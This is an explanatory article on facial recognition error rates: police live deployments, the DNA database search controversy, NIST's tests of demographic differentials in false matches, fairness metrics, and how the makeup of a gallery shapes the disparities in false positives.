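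Those four deployments scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them false. At a rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces, the most likely result for that many people is no false alerts, so a "0%" for a single deployment is weak evidence of the underlying rate. Longer runs are more informative. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, from October 2025 to March 2026, recorded 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces "last year".

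The local news site South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Some correct alerts are not useful. The 2,077 alerts in the annual report led to 962 arrests. In the four January deployments, officers made 15 arrests and took no action on 14 of the 33 alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. This objection is about whom the police put on the list, and it would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

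The force's figures also leave out listed people who walked past without setting off an alert. Nobody knows how many there were, so the FNIR on the street is unknown. A force could bring its false alerts close to zero by setting the threshold so high that it caught almost nobody.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on another base rate, the share of Black people among those scanned. If half of those scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time. If 30% were, this would happen about once in 600 times. The force could publish the ethnic make-up of the crowds, even as a rough estimate, so that others could do this calculation.

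### The dispute over DNA databases

Forensic statisticians have argued about a similar question since the 1990s. When police search a database of N people for DNA found at a crime scene and get exactly one match, is that match weaker evidence against the person than if they had already suspected him and then tested him?

A 1992 report by the US National Research Council recommended that, when a database search finds a DNA match, laboratories test further locations on the genome and present only the statistics for those at trial. Others argued that the search weakens the evidence by a factor of about N, the number of people searched. If an unrelated person has a one in a million chance of matching, a search of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of finding a match by coincidence. The FPIR of a face search is calculated the same way. In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified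 Through a Database*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) reject the claim that a search weakens the evidence, which they call the reduction argument. They accept that a search is more likely to find a chance match, but think this is irrelevant to a trial because the court is judging one person, not the whole database.

They offer an extreme case in which the database holds everyone on earth, the laboratory makes no errors, and exactly one profile matches. The person who matches must be the source, yet under the reduction argument the match would be worthless, because a search of everyone was certain to find somebody. They also point out that a defence lawyer could exploit the argument by asking for a database search after an ordinary match, then claiming that the lack of further matches had weakened the case.

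Balding and Donnelly conclude that the search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger, since it also rules out everyone else in the database. Suppose a million people could have left the DNA, all equally likely beforehand, and 10,000 of them are in the database. The search finds one match and excludes the other 9,999. Of the 990,000 untested people, 0.99 on average would match by coincidence, so the odds that the matching man is the source are 1 to 0.99, a probability of 50.3%. If the police had picked him at random and tested nobody else, 999,999 people would remain untested, and the probability would be 50.0%.

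In 1999, Stockmarr also used likelihood ratios but compared different hypotheses and reached the opposite conclusion. Balding and Donnelly ask whether this man is the source, while Stockmarr asks whether the source is anywhere in the database. In the example, the likelihood ratio is about a million for the man and only 100 for the database. But the starting odds are 1 to 999,999 that the man is the source, and 1 to 99 that the source is in the database, which holds 10,000 of the million people. Multiplying each likelihood ratio by its starting odds gives the same final odds, 1.01 to 1. Meester and Sjerps (2003) argue in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* that looking at these final odds helps to resolve the dispute.

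So the two camps can agree on how likely the man is to be the source, but they disagree about which number an expert should present as the strength of the evidence. Either number can mislead a jury. Jurors who hear "a million" may commit the prosecutor's fallacy and conclude that the man is almost certainly guilty, when the probability is 50%. Jurors who hear "100" may give the match far too little weight if the man was already under suspicion for other reasons.

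The search does change the starting odds. If detectives had already found enough evidence to give the man a 1 in 10 chance of being the source, the same DNA match would raise the odds that he is the source to about 110,000 to 1. A man found only through the database has no such evidence against him. Balding and Donnelly stress that the case as a whole may be much weaker after a search, even though the DNA evidence is no weaker.

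### What carries over to faces

Starting odds matter here as they do with DNA. Suppose a camera records a robber who is equally likely to be any of 10 million people. The police use the invented model to search a gallery of a million of them, and one face scores above the threshold. About nine of the 9 million people outside the gallery would also score above it, so the man who matched has roughly a 10% chance of being the robber. Also as with DNA, the search has ruled out everyone else in the gallery, apart from the 1% chance that the model would miss the robber if he were there.

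This calculation needs a known match probability, which is often unavailable for a face search. An investigative search always returns somebody, so returning a particular man is not evidence that he is the person in the photograph. His score could be evidence, but only if the police know how often strangers score that high with the same algorithm and photographs of similarly poor quality.

Errors in the records can matter more than coincidence. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition*, a set of slides that applies DNA reasoning to voice recognition, argues that if a handling error is much more likely than coincidence to produce a match, the probability of coincidence may hardly matter. If one custody photograph in 10,000 carried the wrong name, an FMR of one in a billion would do little to protect the person wrongly named.

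The most important difference from a DNA search is that a face search selects people who look like the culprit. Balding and Donnelly compare two cases with the same evidence, a DNA match and a shaky eyewitness. In one case the witness comes first, and in the other the database search does. They argue that the order should make no difference to the jury, but they assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent. That is reasonable for DNA, because an innocent man whose DNA matches by chance is no more likely than anyone else to look like the culprit. An innocent man whom a face search picks out does look like the culprit, at least to the software and often to people too.

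Suppose a witness would pick out the real robber's photograph 80% of the time and a random innocent man's 5% of the time. The witness's identification then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the 10% chance that the matched man is the robber to 64%. But if the witness would pick out a close lookalike half the time, the ratio is 1.6, and the chance rises to only 15%. A detective who compares the two photographs faces the same problem, because the software has already measured much of the resemblance the detective sees. A fingerprint or a phone's location does not depend on the man's face, so it keeps its full weight after a face search.

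## Demographic differentials in NIST's tests

Unlike the invented model in the earlier examples, real models confuse some pairs of strangers more often than others. Biometrics specialists use the term "demographic differential" when an algorithm makes an error more often for one group than for another at the same threshold. The groups may differ in sex, age, race or region of birth. NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

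A group can have more false matches, more misses, or more of one and fewer of the other. Grother and colleagues complained in their 2019 study that academic papers and news reports often discuss "accuracy" without specifying which error they mean.

### One threshold for everyone

Researchers working with the US Department of Homeland Security distinguish a difference in scores from a difference in outcomes. If comparisons between elderly Asian men tend to score higher than comparisons between young Asian women, the difference affects people only once an operator sets a threshold and the higher scores produce extra false matches.

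Nearly all systems use a single threshold, because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the probe photograph. A fair comparison between groups therefore has to use a single threshold too. Many academic studies instead choose a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate (FMR), and then compare the miss rates.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. At a threshold of 3.0, an algorithm has an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1% for group A. For group B, it has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and an FNMR of 0.5%. To bring group B's FMR down to 1 in 100,000, the researcher has to raise the threshold to 3.4, which raises group B's FNMR to 2%. The researcher would then report that the algorithm misses group B twice as often as group A at the same FMR. But the system on sale uses a threshold of 3.0 for everyone, so it misses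 group B half as often as group A and falsely matches members of group B 100 times as often.

Grother and colleagues discounted one earlier study of custody photographs partly because its method hid any differences in false matches. That study had reported better results for men, older people and white people.

### Random impostors make a model look better

Testers have often measured the FMR on random pairs of people, even though most of these pairs are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues sorted people by 24 countries of birth, five age groups and two sexes. If all these groups were the same size, only one random pair in 240 would share all three. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an algorithm falsely matched 1 in 1,000 of the pairs that share all three and none of the others. Its FMR over random pairs would be 1 in 240,000.

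Grother and colleagues think testers picked up the habit from fingerprints. The fine detail of a fingerprint seems to develop without much genetic influence, so a stranger of the same sex and origin should be no more likely to match than any other stranger. Faces are different, because people inherit much of how they look.

The team compared 442,019 photographs from applications for immigration benefits with 441,517 photographs of other people, running all 195 billion comparisons with each of 126 verification algorithms. They had set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 on randomly paired US mugshots from a separate collection. They then measured the FMR for increasingly demographically similar pairs. Within every country, it was more than ten times higher for pairs of the same country, sex and age group than for random pairs.

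The increase was also uneven. For an algorithm from Imperial College London, comparing people of the same sex and country but any age produced a false match in about 1 comparison in 22,000 among Polish people and 1 in 420 among Vietnamese people. The first rate is close to the one intended when the threshold was set, and the second is 80 times the intended rate. NIST's *Annex 8* (2019) charts the same steps for the other algorithms, ending with women over 65 from the same country, who often have the highest FMR.

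In a much smaller experiment for the Department of Homeland Security, with 363 volunteers and a leading commercial algorithm, pairing impostors with people of the same age, sex and race raised false positives about a hundredfold over random pairing.

When testing uses matched pairs, the operator needs a higher threshold to keep the FMR at a chosen level among people who look alike, so more genuine users fail to match. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade accepts part of this increase in failures by using only same-sex pairs in the tests it sponsors.

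### What the 2019 study found in one-to-one comparisons

Before 2019, research on demographic differentials covered only verification, often with a few hundred people and a handful of algorithms. Grother and colleagues then tested 189 algorithms on millions of photographs. Theirs was the first study to separate false positives from false negatives consistently, and the first to cover one-to-many search.

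False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Which groups fared worst depended on the error and on the photographs, which came from US government files:

| Photographs | Most false positives | Most false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration applications (high quality) | People born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; fewest for Eastern Europe | Too few errors to measure differences well |
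| Police mugshots | American Indians, with raised rates for African Americans and Asians | Asians and American Indians; fewest for Black people |
| Border crossings (lower quality) | Not the focus of this test | People born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |

With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, a smaller effect than that of race. The oldest adults and the youngest children had more false positives than middle-aged people.

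The regional pattern was reversed in some algorithms from East Asia. Several Chinese developers, including Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and Tencent, and Toshiba in Japan, submitted algorithms with low false match rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for white faces. So East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart. The Chinese companies probably had more Chinese faces to train on. In a statement reported by Courthouse News, Grother called the result an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might lead to fairer outcomes.

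The study did not test that explanation or try to establish causes. In 2019 developers also had little reason to close the gaps, because they did well in NIST's tests mainly by reducing misses overall. NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

False negatives depended more on the photographs. There were hardly any when both photographs were good, as with the immigration applications. False negatives also become more common as the time between two photographs grows, and Grother and colleagues suspected that this time gap, rather than race, might explain the demographic differences among mugshots.

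Less accurate algorithms had more false negatives and larger demographic gaps in their false negative rates. These rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the algorithm. Because of this variation, NIST did not average results across algorithms, which it compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer uses a single algorithm, whose error rates may be far from the average.

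### Searches were sometimes fairer

NIST's *Annex 16* (2019) describes three one-to-many search experiments, each of which varied one characteristic. The first used a gallery of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men, all aged about 20 to 40. The second compared white men with white women, and the third compared Black men with Black women. The two groups in each experiment were equal in size so that neither had more chances to match.

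The researchers then set the threshold so that white men had a chosen false positive identification rate (FPIR), such as 0.3%, and measured the other groups' FPIR at that threshold. White men were an arbitrary baseline. Balanced galleries like these isolate the algorithm's own behaviour, but no real agency's gallery is balanced this way.

The gaps found in verification usually appeared in searches too. African American women had higher false positive rates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, though not with the most accurate algorithms. Grother and colleagues could not detect false positive differentials in search algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. One of these, NEC-3, was on many measures the most accurate they had tested.

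An "undetectable" differential may still be present. Each group had 100,000 non-mated searches, so an FPIR of 0.3% produces about 300 false positives per group. That is enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but a 10% difference could be mistaken for chance.

The same algorithms also kept their FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grew, which suggests that they normalise scores or do something similar. If an algorithm inflates scores for one group's faces, the inflation can be detected and corrected in a search by using comparisons with the whole gallery, whereas verification has only two photographs and no gallery for reference.

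In investigative searches, FPIR is 100% for every group, so the algorithm cannot have a false positive differential. Any difference between groups then arises when a person reviews the candidate list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies and depends on how their sex and race relate to those of the faces they review.

### Current one-to-one results

In his 2026 talk, Grother showed false match rates for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics on pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The 2019 study has a similar chart for the Imperial College algorithm, with men aged 35 to 50. Both thresholds had a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

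| Both men born in | Imperial College algorithm, 2019 | Innovatrics algorithm, shown in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 29,500 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Mexico | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Japan | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,600 |

The Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched Vietnamese men 15 times as often as Polish men, and the Imperial College algorithm did so more than 40 times as often. Both falsely matched Ghanaian men 15 to 18 times as often as Polish men. The algorithms come from different developers and were tested on different age bands, so these results do not establish a trend, but they do show that a gap of this kind persists in software that NIST chose to present in 2026.

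Grother's chart also includes pairs from different countries. Comparing Ghanaian men with Nigerian men produced about one false match in 2,400 comparisons, while comparing Ghanaian men with Polish men produced at most one in a million. A single rate for all these pairs would understate the risk to a Ghanaian whose lookalike is most likely to come from West Africa.

NIST publishes such figures for every algorithm in its one-to-one test. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, which the agency updates, divides people into 50 groups by region, age band and sex (five regions, five age bands and two sexes), and compares only people within the same group. The page lists the best and worst FMR of any group, and ratios such as women's FMR to men's, or that of people over 65 to that of people aged 20 to 35. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported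 that when the agency updated its one-to-one results in September 2026, the leading vendors had changed but the demographic disparities persisted.

### Current one-to-many results

NIST now runs a separate demographic test for one-to-many search, which it explained in slides updated in December 2025. The gallery holds 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults. The probes are 858,098 better photographs, taken in application offices, of people who may or may not be in the gallery. NIST has no records of ethnicity for them, so it uses country of birth and includes only countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two sexes and four regions (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia) give eight groups.

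With one of NIST's example algorithms, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. With another, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for East European women. With a third, no group's rate was more than three times that for East European women. A police force or airport that chooses software without checking these figures could end up with a gap as large as the first or as small as the third.

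The ratios also depend on who is in the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. In a plain search, an East Asian woman who is not enrolled has over three times as many chances to match someone of her own group as an unenrolled East European woman. Adjusting for group size reduces the 200-fold gap to roughly 60-fold per comparison and raises the West African gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold. NIST warns that the table is not a general guide to other galleries and recommends using it to compare algorithms on this one.

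The search test leaves out age, although the 2019 study found large differences between old and middle-aged people. An operator whose watchlist includes many old people would have to look at the one-to-one results, which apply only if the vendor submitted the same model to both tests.

### Summarising many groups in one number

A table with 50 error rates per algorithm is hard to use, so NIST also publishes summary measures. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 has required two of them since 2024.

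The first measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. If four groups have rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 per million comparisons, the product is 16, the geometric mean is 2, and the measure is 16 ÷ 2 = 8. A value of 1 means all groups have the same rate. The geometric mean suits error rates that differ by factors of ten or a hundred because one very high rate raises it much less than it raises an ordinary average.

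The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate. In the example, three of the six pairs differ by 15 and three by 0, for an average of 7.5. The average rate is 4.75, so the coefficient is 7.5 ÷ 9.5 = 0.79. The coefficient can range from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when all the errors fall on one group.

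The two can disagree about which of two algorithms is fairer:

| | False matches per million, by group | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1, 1, 1, 16 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm B | 1, 1, 100, 100 | 10 | 0.65 |

Algorithm A is fairer by the first measure and algorithm B by the second. The Gini coefficient favours B because its errors fall on two groups instead of one, although both of those groups have more than six times the error rate of any group under A. Neither measure accounts for the overall error rate, so an algorithm with rates a thousand times higher in every group would get the same scores. The first measure also cannot be calculated if a group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

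According to Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026), research by the testing company Fime and academic partners similarly showed that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. Buyers also need a limit for judging whether a system is fair enough, but Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had ever formally specified one for any biometric application.

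NIST's measures show that false match rates differ between demographic groups far more than false non-match rates do. In July 2022, the worst group's FNMR was almost always one to two times the geometric mean, while the worst group's FMR was from just over 6 to more than 300 times the mean, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The vendor Corsight AI announced at the time that it had achieved equal false match rates for Black and white men and women, yet its score for false matches across all of NIST's groups was 20.63. Both can be true, because an algorithm can have equal rates for those four groups and a higher rate for another, such as the very old.

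### Are the rates too small to matter?

Industry groups responded to the 2019 study by pointing to the absolute error rates. The Security Industry Association (2020) stressed that verification algorithms generally had error rates below 1%, and often below 0.5%, and that only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group. In its example, one group's error rate of 0.1% is four times another's rate of 0.025%, but the system is right at least 99.9% of the time for both. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* applies the same reasoning to countries, where one rate can be 100 times another while nearly all stay below 1%.

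This is a reasonable point about many one-to-one checks. If a passport gate sees 100 impostors among a million travellers, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.025% lets through 0.025 impostors on average, and an FMR of 0.1% lets through 0.1. Grother and colleagues accept that where impostors almost never try, only the miss rate matters. But an FMR of 1% would be poor even for verification. It is more than 300 times the 3 in 100,000 at which NIST sets its thresholds, and would be intolerable for unlocking a phone.

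The argument fails for searches because, as NIST points out, searching a gallery multiplies a small rate, and the gap between two groups widens with it. If the association's two rates are treated as false match rates, searching a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe gives an FPIR of 22% at the 0.025% rate and 63% at the 0.1% rate. The gap between the groups grows from less than a tenth of a percentage point in a single comparison to 41 points in the search. A higher threshold would lower both rates but would not by itself make them equal.

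The association could fairly reply that some of the best search algorithms do not produce more false positives as the database grows, and that an agency can buy one of them.

In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the best algorithms show no significant bias. It also argues that the poor ones should not count for much, because NIST tests anything a developer submits, including software that has never left the laboratory. Some of the lowest-ranked algorithms missed up to 99% of genuine matches. ITIF's claim about the best algorithms is well supported for searches, where some had undetectable differentials.

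ITIF's evidence on verification is weaker. ITIF cites 17 leading algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of Black women and at most 0.85% of white men. These are false negatives, for which NIST found small demographic differences. An algorithm can have a low miss rate for Black women and still have a high false match rate. If it gives all comparisons between Black women higher scores, more genuine pairs will pass the threshold, and so will more pairs of strangers. Grother and colleagues mention a study led by the Florida Institute of Technology that found this combination in mugshots, with fewer misses and more false positives for African Americans than for white people. ITIF's figures cannot rule out the same pattern in its 17 algorithms because they cover only false negatives.

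### Are NIST's photographs too clean?

Other critics argued that NIST's tests made the technology look better than it is. Most photographs in the 2019 study were well-lit, front-facing portraits that met official standards. One critic said tests on such pictures "don't translate to everyday scenarios".

Grother and colleagues replied that the demographic effects, especially the raised false positives, appeared even in high-quality images. Poor photography therefore cannot be their only cause. NIST now attributes false positives mainly to the similarity of faces, which a sharper picture does not remove, and says they vary between groups when an algorithm gives one group's comparisons higher scores than another's. This can happen when the training data include too few faces from the higher-scoring group.

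The team also pointed out that many government systems routinely use official portraits. In the 1990s, long before it had face recognition software, the FBI asked NIST to develop good practice for taking mugshots, and that work explicitly accounted for both dark and light skin. The study's lower-quality images included border photographs, which officers take in a hurry.

The criticism is stronger for false negatives. NIST itself lists several causes that can make the software miss one group more often: underexposure of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. Good portraits avoid these problems, so tests on them provide little evidence of how often a badly lit camera would miss people. A laboratory study for the Department of Homeland Security, with 525 volunteers, found that different cameras produced markedly different images of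 the same people. Changing only the camera could therefore change the differential.

The 2019 study used no images from the internet or surveillance video. Grother's 2026 slides cover low-resolution and turned faces but do not break down the extra false matches by demographic group. Based on the portrait results, an operator of street cameras can expect false matches to be unequal across groups, but would have to test with its own cameras to measure the difference.

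## Who is enrolled and who is searched

NIST's tests often found that false match rates (FMRs) for single comparisons differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In a search, the gap between two groups also depends on how many members of each are in the gallery, and the number of people affected depends on whose faces the operator searches. An operator who knows the FMR between every pair of groups can estimate both in advance.

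### A table of who matches whom

The calculation starts with a table, or matrix, that has a row for each group of people searched and a column for each group enrolled. Each cell holds the FMR for comparisons between those two groups. For a given algorithm and threshold, the table stays the same whatever gallery the operator uses.

To find how many false matches an average search for a woman produces, take the women's row, multiply each cell by the number of photographs enrolled from that column's group, and add up the results. This is the N × FMR calculation done separately for each group. Multiplying the sum by the number of women searched gives the total for women. NIST writes the whole calculation as:

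number of false positives = people searched × cross-group false match rates × people enrolled

The first and last terms are vectors that list the number of searches and the number of gallery entries for each group. The middle term is the matrix.

NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody falsely matches someone of the other sex.

| | 20,000 women enrolled | 80,000 men enrolled | Average false matches per search |
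|---|---|---|---|
| Woman searched | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Man searched | 0 | 1 in 10 million | 0.008 |

If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, none of them enrolled, the women get about 200 false positives and the men about 8. Women are a fifth of the gallery but receive 96% of the false positives.

The FMR for women is 100 times the rate for men, yet the gap in this search is only 25-fold, because an unenrolled man has four times as many people of his own sex to match. Other galleries of 100,000 would give other ratios with the same algorithm and threshold:

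| Women enrolled | Men enrolled | False matches per 1,000 women searched | False matches per 1,000 men searched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 800 | 2 | 400 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| 990 | 99,010 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1 |

These figures are averages, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is slightly lower. For a group i, the single-group formula becomes:

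FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of gallery entries from group j, and ∏ⱼ multiplies together the bracketed terms for all enrolled groups.

In a gallery of only 200 women and 800 men, the ratio between the two rates would still be 25, but the difference would shrink from about 19 percentage points to 0.19. IDSL (2022), a research laboratory that tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, told Maryland legislators that no formula can determine which differences are material, because that is a policy decision.

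The mix of people searched changes the overall error rate. In NIST's example, 208 false positives in 2,000 searches give an FPIR of 10.4%. If the same camera stood outside a venue where 1,900 of the 2,000 visitors were men, it would produce about 35 false positives, a rate of 1.8%. Because the rate can change this much with the same algorithm, threshold and gallery, an FPIR measured on one crowd may be badly wrong for another.

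### The person searched and the person enrolled

Every false match involves two people, and it can harm either of them. After a false match from a street camera, the police stop the passer-by. After one from a crime scene photograph, they suspect the person enrolled in the gallery.

In NIST's example, the gap in risk between women and men is 100-fold among enrolled people, compared with 25-fold among people who are searched. The 200 false matches for women are spread over 20,000 enrolled women, an average of one for every 100, while the 8 for men are spread over 80,000 enrolled men, or one for every 10,000.

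Searching for more women would raise the risk to each woman already in the gallery, but enrolling more women would not change it. If the police searched for 1,900 men and 100 women, an enrolled woman's risk would fall to one in 1,000 and an enrolled man's would rise to about one in 5,300, so hers would be about five times his.

### Broad and narrow homogeneity

NIST describes two special forms of the matrix. With broad homogeneity, every cell holds the same FMR, so any two strangers are equally likely to match, whatever groups they belong to. Specialists widely believe this is true of fingerprints and irises. With narrow homogeneity, false matches happen only within a group, at the same rate in every group.

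The two forms have different effects when the gallery is skewed. The table below assumes an FMR of 1 in a million and a gallery of 10,000. The last row adds a third case where false matches again happen only within a group, but women's FMR is four times men's.

| | FPIR with 9,000 men and 1,000 women enrolled | FPIR with 5,000 of each enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Broad homogeneity | Men 1%, women 1% | Men 1%, women 1% |
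| Narrow homogeneity | Men 0.9%, women 0.1% | Men 0.5%, women 0.5% |
| Women's rate four times men's | Men 0.9%, women 0.4% | Men 0.5%, women 2% |

Under broad homogeneity, a balanced gallery makes no difference to the people searched. Under narrow homogeneity, it makes their rates equal. In the third case, balancing the gallery reverses and widens the gap.

At the same FMR, broad homogeneity produces more false positives than narrow homogeneity, because everyone in the gallery is a possible false match for everyone searched. NIST notes that the operator could offset this by changing the threshold.

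John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury coined the term "broad homogeneity" for the tendency of face recognition to give higher scores to strangers who share a sex and race. The term is confusing because this effect is closer to what NIST calls narrow homogeneity.

### Evidence of a same-group effect

Howard, Sirotin and Vemury showed the effect in one commercial algorithm in 2019. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues tested five more, with an iris recognition algorithm as a control. They used photographs of 333 volunteers, mostly Black or white, and produced about 21.6 million scores. For each volunteer, they found the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded. With all five face algorithms, that score was higher when the other people shared the volunteer's sex and race than when they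 differed in both. The iris algorithm showed no such pattern.

The study had too few volunteers to measure false match rates of one in a million, but it could show that scores shift upwards within a group. Larger tests support this finding. According to *Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022), NIST's data showed the effect in all 138 algorithms examined. In the paper's own face tests, 80% of false positives were between people of the same race and sex, while false positives in iris recognition were random with respect to both.

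False matches also occur between groups, so real matrices fall short of narrow homogeneity. For instance, NIST found significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20. A prediction that leaves out the cells that compare different groups will be too low for people of that age.

### The watchlist imbalance effect

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested whether the matrix predicts false positives in searches. They call the effect of an uneven gallery the watchlist imbalance effect. They ran ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, on police-style portraits of about 13,000 people from the academic collection MORPH, after removing twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images. They measured the FMR within and between the sexes, used it to predict the FPIR of searches, then ran the searches on balanced galleries and on galleries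 in which one sex made up 75% or 90%.

In single comparisons, women falsely matched other women almost four times as often as men matched other men. False matches between the sexes were about ten times rarer than within them. Setting the men's rate at 1, the women's at 4 and the rate between the sexes at 0.1 gives rough predictions for each gallery:

| Gallery | Predicted ratio of women's FPIR to men's | Result of the searches |
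|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 19 | Very large gap, women worse off |
| 75% women | 9 | Very large gap, women worse off |
| Balanced | 4 | Women worse off |
| 75% men | 1.4 | Nearly equal |
| 90% men | 0.5 | Men worse off |

By these rounded figures, women and men would have equal rates in a gallery of about 81% men. An auditor who tested this algorithm only on such a gallery could conclude that it treats women and men alike, although it is four times as likely to confuse two women as two men.

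The formula somewhat overestimated the FPIR but predicted the ratio between women and men very closely. If a few probes produced many of the false matches, the formula would be expected to overestimate the FPIR for both sexes, and the error would largely cancel out of the ratio. The study covers one algorithm and one collection and compares groups only by sex, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular ratio in a commercial system.

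NIST has since applied the formula in reverse to its own demographic test of one-to-many search. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for unenrolled East European women returned a false positive, then divided each group's FPIR by the number of that group's entries in the gallery to get an implied FMR. The implied FMR for East European women was roughly 1 in 15 million. At the same threshold, one algorithm's implied FMR for West African women was 125 times that for East European men.

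Without this correction, even an algorithm with perfect narrow homogeneity would show a nearly ninefold gap in FPIR between East Asian and West African women, the largest and smallest groups in NIST's gallery. The calculation assumes that false matches never happen across groups, which is a fair approximation because NIST chose regions far apart. It also assumes that the formula is correct, so the implied rates do not test it. Testing the formula would require comparing the implied rates with rates measured directly in one-to-one comparisons of similar photographs with the same model.

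### Attempts to remove the imbalance

An operator can balance a gallery by removing or adding people, but both have drawbacks in a plain search. Removing men from a gallery of 9,000 men and 1,000 women lowers the FPIR for men, but the system can no longer find the men who were removed. Adding 8,000 women raises the FPIR for women to the men's level without lowering it for men.

Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that future work could balance galleries artificially, for example with synthetic faces. In a plain search, if a woman matches a synthetic face, an operator would discard the match because the face belongs to no real person. Discarding all such matches brings back the original imbalance, while keeping them adds false alarms.

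They also suggest varying the threshold with the demographics of the two faces being compared. The software would then have to classify people by sex or race, which would introduce errors of its own. Drozdowski and colleagues see a trade-off between overall accuracy and equity.

Another approach is to change the matrix instead of the gallery, by removing the facial features that make members of a group resemble each other. Howard and colleagues estimated that patterns tied to sex and race accounted for 10% of the variation in scores on average, and between 6% and 14% for individual algorithms. When they rebuilt the scores without those patterns, the scores of same-group and different-group strangers moved closer together, but genuine matches became harder to separate from strangers. *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020),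 a conference presentation of the same work, reports that the best face algorithm still separated matches from strangers better after the removal than any of the others had before it.

Vemury and colleagues later tried this on templates from two versions of ArcFace. They identified the sex and race patterns in one set of people, removed those patterns, and compared false match rates between groups using five fairness measures. All five improved, both for the original people and for a second set who were not used to identify the patterns. But the second set produced only 36,864 comparisons, or about 37 false matches at the chosen false match rate of 1 in 1,000, which is too few to show how well the correction would work in a search of millions.

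Developers have mostly tried instead to give each group a similar false match rate (FMR) against its own members. Biometric Update's *DHS suggests face biometrics bias reduction method, quantifies demographic effects* reported Howard's view that research on fairness in one-to-one matching may not give accurate insight into one-to-many searches. For example, narrow homogeneity meets the developers' goal exactly, but in a gallery of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, it gives men nine times the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of women.

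### Over-representation in police galleries

Custody photographs do not represent the population. Howard and colleagues cite research by privacy advocates showing that African American men can make up the majority of a US police gallery. Howard and colleagues predict that if neither person is in such a gallery, a Black man would get a higher top score, on average, than a white woman. This matters even for investigators who use no threshold, because the wrong candidates at the top of a Black man's list would tend to look more convincing.

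Where police use a threshold, racial disparities in the gallery, the searches and the algorithm's FMR multiply to produce the disparity in false positives. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white men, and false matches occur only within each group. The police hold three times as many photographs of Black men as of white men, their cameras scan Black men twice as often, and the algorithm's FMR is five times as high for Black men. Black men would then receive 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 times as many false positives as white men. An algorithm with equal FMRs would reduce the gap to sixfold. To remove the rest, the police would have to change whom they enrol and where they put the cameras.

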